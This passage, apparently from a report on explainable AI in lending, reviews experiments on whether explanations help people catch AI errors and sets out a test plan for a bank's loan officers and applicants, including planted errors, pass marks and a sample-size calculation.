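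The loan scorecard could have the same effect. An officer checking that 50 + 8 makes 58 may not ask why someone with a $50,000 salary and no debts has only $4,000 in the bank. The experiments suggest that the bank should flag unusual inputs and ask the officer for a provisional decision before showing the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, but they did not test this.

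A readable model may still be a good choice for lending. The participants in these tests were members of the public with little at stake, they estimated prices instead of making yes-or-no decisions, and none of them had to explain a refusal to a customer. A readable formula also helps an auditor predict where a model will fail, as it helped the researchers see that extra bathrooms would make the model's estimates wrong. But a bank cannot count readability as protection against errors until it has tested whether its own officers can use it to catch them.

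### When explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 students on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI answered six of them correctly. The four groups were shown different kinds of support.

| What the group saw | Agreement with correct answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
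| The answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations improved both agreement and error recovery. Only the students who saw these explanations beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer, but they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

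A separate experiment with 100 students used visual puzzles and had a different result. Error recovery was 16.2% with a language model's explanation and 37.5% with probabilities, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than patterns of shapes. In the legal questions, the AI often gave wrong answers a high probability, which made the probabilities less useful as a warning.

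Each group had only 20 students, who all saw the same four wrong answers on the legal questions, so each group had 80 chances to catch an error. Students with explanations caught 38, while those with the answer alone caught 22. With only four wrong answers, one explanation with an obvious flaw could account for much of the difference. The gain in accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but a bank shouldn't expect the same gain from its own loan files.

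### What explanations add on average

Across many experiments, adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improved people's performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments that compared showing people a prediction alone with showing them a prediction and an explanation. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is a gain of about 0.9 percentage points.

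Even that figure may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People given both predictions and explanations outperformed people given no support by 0.52 standard deviations, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the prediction.

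Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover far more evidence on generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the review. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. A bank should therefore not assume that an officer who sees an AI's score will outperform the score used on its own.

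Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This seems to conflict with Haag's result, but Vaccaro and colleagues compared different experiments, which may have differed in other ways too, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiments. Haag's figures are therefore better evidence of what an explanation itself adds. They are less informative about language models, because the review concentrated on feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases.

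One reason for the small average gain is that some explanations contain little that people could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, separating how much an explanation could improve people's decisions from how much it did. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people didn't already have. But when they looked for deceptive texts, the explanations improved their decisions. Before recruiting officers for a test, a bank can check whether its explanation contains anything that would reveal a wrong score.

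People may also need to learn when an explanation is misleading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports a reanalysis of 74 studies. When participants received feedback on outcomes, explanations were associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with worse results. The evidence is tentative because few experiments varied the feedback directly. The lack of feedback is still a concern in lending, where officers may wait years to learn about a default and never learn that a refused applicant would have repaid. Training officers on old loans with known outcomes would give them some of this feedback.

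Making explanations more persuasive is unlikely to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment with 320 people, those who saw persuasive explanations did not make better decisions than those who saw only the prediction. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the AI, and the share was lower among those who saw persuasive explanations. A supplier should not choose an explanation on the grounds that officers accept more outputs when they see it.

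### An experiment with radiologists

Some explanations can help professionals, and others can mislead them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

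Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI. When both the top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's top diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% for the plain diagnosis. The list seems to have made wrong advice harder to reject, even though showing alternatives looks like a safeguard against hasty conclusions.

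The comparison isn't entirely fair, because asking for a different format also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the plain format and 65% with the list, counting only its top entry, so the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also had better advice. Their advantage remained after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, though this left out many of the cases where AI could make a difference.

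*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a set of experiments in which explanations gave expert dermatologists no benefit beyond that of the AI's advice. A bank should therefore keep the model's outputs fixed when it tests an explanation, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. Otherwise it may mistake an improvement in the model for a benefit of the explanation.

### Testing lawyers' and affected people's understanding

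All of these experiments tested people who make decisions. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) presented legal experts with several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. The study drew on nine questionnaires and six interviews.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, and they judged an explanation largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights. State and colleagues spoke to too few people to show how common these opinions are, and none took part as a refused applicant. But if specialists in law and AI struggle with an explanation, the bank has little reason to expect its customers to understand it. The experts' standard also suggests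 that asking applicants to use a notice to challenge a refusal would be a better test than asking them whether the notice is clear.

An explanation can also hide discrimination while containing only true information. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy sounds more impressive than it is.

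The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and the name of the university that had built the system. Another also saw accuracy figures. The group with the most information saw all of this, plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's grades.

The people with the most information followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also trusted the model more than the people with the least information did. Three of the 83 participants partly identified the two inputs that drove the predictions, and nobody named both correctly. The experiment shows why a bank should ask people to name the inputs, because a long list of facts about an applicant can make it look as though the model used them all. It does not show that every explanation hides discrimination,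 since Correll and colleagues deliberately left out charts that would have exposed the model.

Telling people directly about a model's bias may work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone, but the improvement over the recommendation without a chart was only marginal.

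Daish and colleagues balanced the recommendations and generated the bias figures at random, so participants reacted to a warning and did not have to find bias in a real model. The two experiments suggest that people can respond to a clear warning about discrimination but may not discover it from other details. The auditor should therefore measure discrimination and tell the officers about it, rather than rely on them to notice it.

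### A test plan for the bank

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard has six requirements, T1.1 to T1.6, for systems that inform decisions by or about people. They cover both the officer and the applicant, which many tests of explanations do not. Each team decides what counts as interpreting a system "reasonably well" under the standard, so the bank has to set its own pass marks. Those in this table are illustrative.

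| Requirement | What the standard asks for | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| T1.1 | Identify who uses the outputs and who is subject to the decisions | List loan officers, appeals reviewers and applicants, including people with limited English or little experience of credit |
| T1.2 | Design the system so that both groups can interpret it and stay alert to automation bias | Prepare the officer's screen, the refusal notice and the contest-ready file |
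| T1.3 | Define a test and its measures | Fix the cases, the planted errors and the scoring rules before anyone takes part |
| T1.4 | Set criteria for release | Officers recover at least 50% of wrong outputs and accept at least 90% of correct ones; at least 80% of applicants name both inputs and find a wrong balance, and no more than 10% dispute a correct file |
| T1.5 | Run the test, record the results and decide how often to repeat it | Test before launch, every year, and whenever the model or the screen changes |
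| T1.6 | If the system misses a criterion, agree a plan with reviewers for managing the gap | Keep the score out of refusals until the fault is fixed and new participants pass |

The last row is stricter than Microsoft's text, which requires a plan but does not require the team to delay release. A plan may be enough for a tool that sorts files, but it is not enough for refusals, because applicants would be harmed by the gap while the bank worked on it.

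The bank needs three groups of officers: one that sees no score, one that sees only the score, and one that sees the score and its explanation. Without the second group, the bank cannot tell what the explanation adds. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a similar experiment on loan approvals, in which participants practised on eight applications before deciding another eight. The bank should use its own officers, its real screen and its normal time limits, because an officer who has ten minutes for a test file and two for a real one will do better in the test than at work.

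The planted errors should cover the ways a real decision can go wrong.

| Planted error | Who should catch it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a balance of $4,000, but the bank statement shows $14,500 | Officer and applicant | Identifies the figure and asks for a correction |
| The data are correct, but the file contains a signed contract for a much better-paid job | Officer | Takes the contract into account and records why it does or does not change the decision |
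| The explanation gives the balance's effect to income, and income's effect to the balance | Officer | Does not pass the reason on to the applicant |
| Two files differ only in the applicant's religion, but the recommendations differ | Officer who sees both files | Stops the decision and reports it |

The swapped explanation follows a method from medicine. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions of different inputs in ten cases without telling the doctors that the explanations were faulty. A bank should tell its officers beforehand that some files may contain errors, without saying which, and explain the planted errors afterwards. None of the test files should lead to a real decision.

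Applicants can take a shorter test. Each person receives an invented refusal notice, a file prepared for contesting the decision and a bank statement, and then answers four questions without help: what data the model used, whether any of it is wrong, what they would do next and whom they would contact. Half the files should contain no error, so that people who dispute everything do not pass.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes scoring advice on how to get a loan next time by whether people follow it and how much they benefit if they do. If 50% of applicants follow the bank's advice and 60% of those then get a loan, the advice has worked for 30% of applicants. Correct advice that is too hard to follow would score close to zero.

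Kenny and colleagues also tried using language models in place of human participants. The models' rankings of different explanations tended to match people's, though the match was uncertain for several models on one of the tasks. The bank could use a language model to discard the worst drafts of a notice at little expense, but it should not use one to decide whether a notice passes. The researchers say their method complements user testing and does not replace it.

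A failed test should lead to a specific repair. If officers miss unusual inputs, the bank can add warnings. If they catch fewer errors with the explanation than with the score alone, the bank should remove or redesign the explanation. If applicants cannot name the inputs, the bank should shorten the notice and put the data first. It should then run the next test with new people and new errors, because officers who have seen the $14,500 bank statement will look for it again.

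A pass mark of 50% for error recovery is slightly above the 47.5% that the best group reached on the legal questions. At that mark, the officer still misses half of the wrong refusals. If applicants then find and reverse 40% of those, 30% of the original errors remain. A bank that finds this unacceptable needs a better model or a second reviewer, because a clearer explanation alone is unlikely to reduce the errors enough.

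### How many cases the test needs

Suppose officers recover 30% of wrong outputs when they see the score alone, and the bank wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of wrong outputs each group must judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

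where p₁ and p₂ are the two recovery rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two risks. With 0.3 and 0.5, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04, or about 90.2, so each group needs 91 wrong outputs. Telling 40% from 50% would take 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. If each officer judges several wrong outputs, a careful officer will catch most of them and a careless one will miss most of them, so each extra case adds less information. The usual correction multiplies n by

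1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of wrong outputs per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's results are, from 0 to 1. With four wrong outputs each and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. Each group then needs 146 wrong outputs, or 37 officers. The bank can estimate ρ from a small pilot.

Correct files add to the total. If 4 of every 20 test files are wrong, 37 officers will judge 740 files in each group. A higher share of errors saves time but makes officers more suspicious than they would be at work. In the legal reasoning experiment, 40% of the AI's answers were wrong. Each group judged only 80 wrong outputs, which is fewer than the 91 in this calculation before the correction.

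Most banks cannot spare 74 loan officers for two groups. The supplier could run the comparison with officers from several of its customers and share the results. A bank with four officers can still test them against a fixed figure. To tell 50% error recovery from 30%, it needs about 44 wrong outputs, or 11 per officer. It can leave out the correction if it only wants results for those four officers, but it then has to test anyone it hires later.
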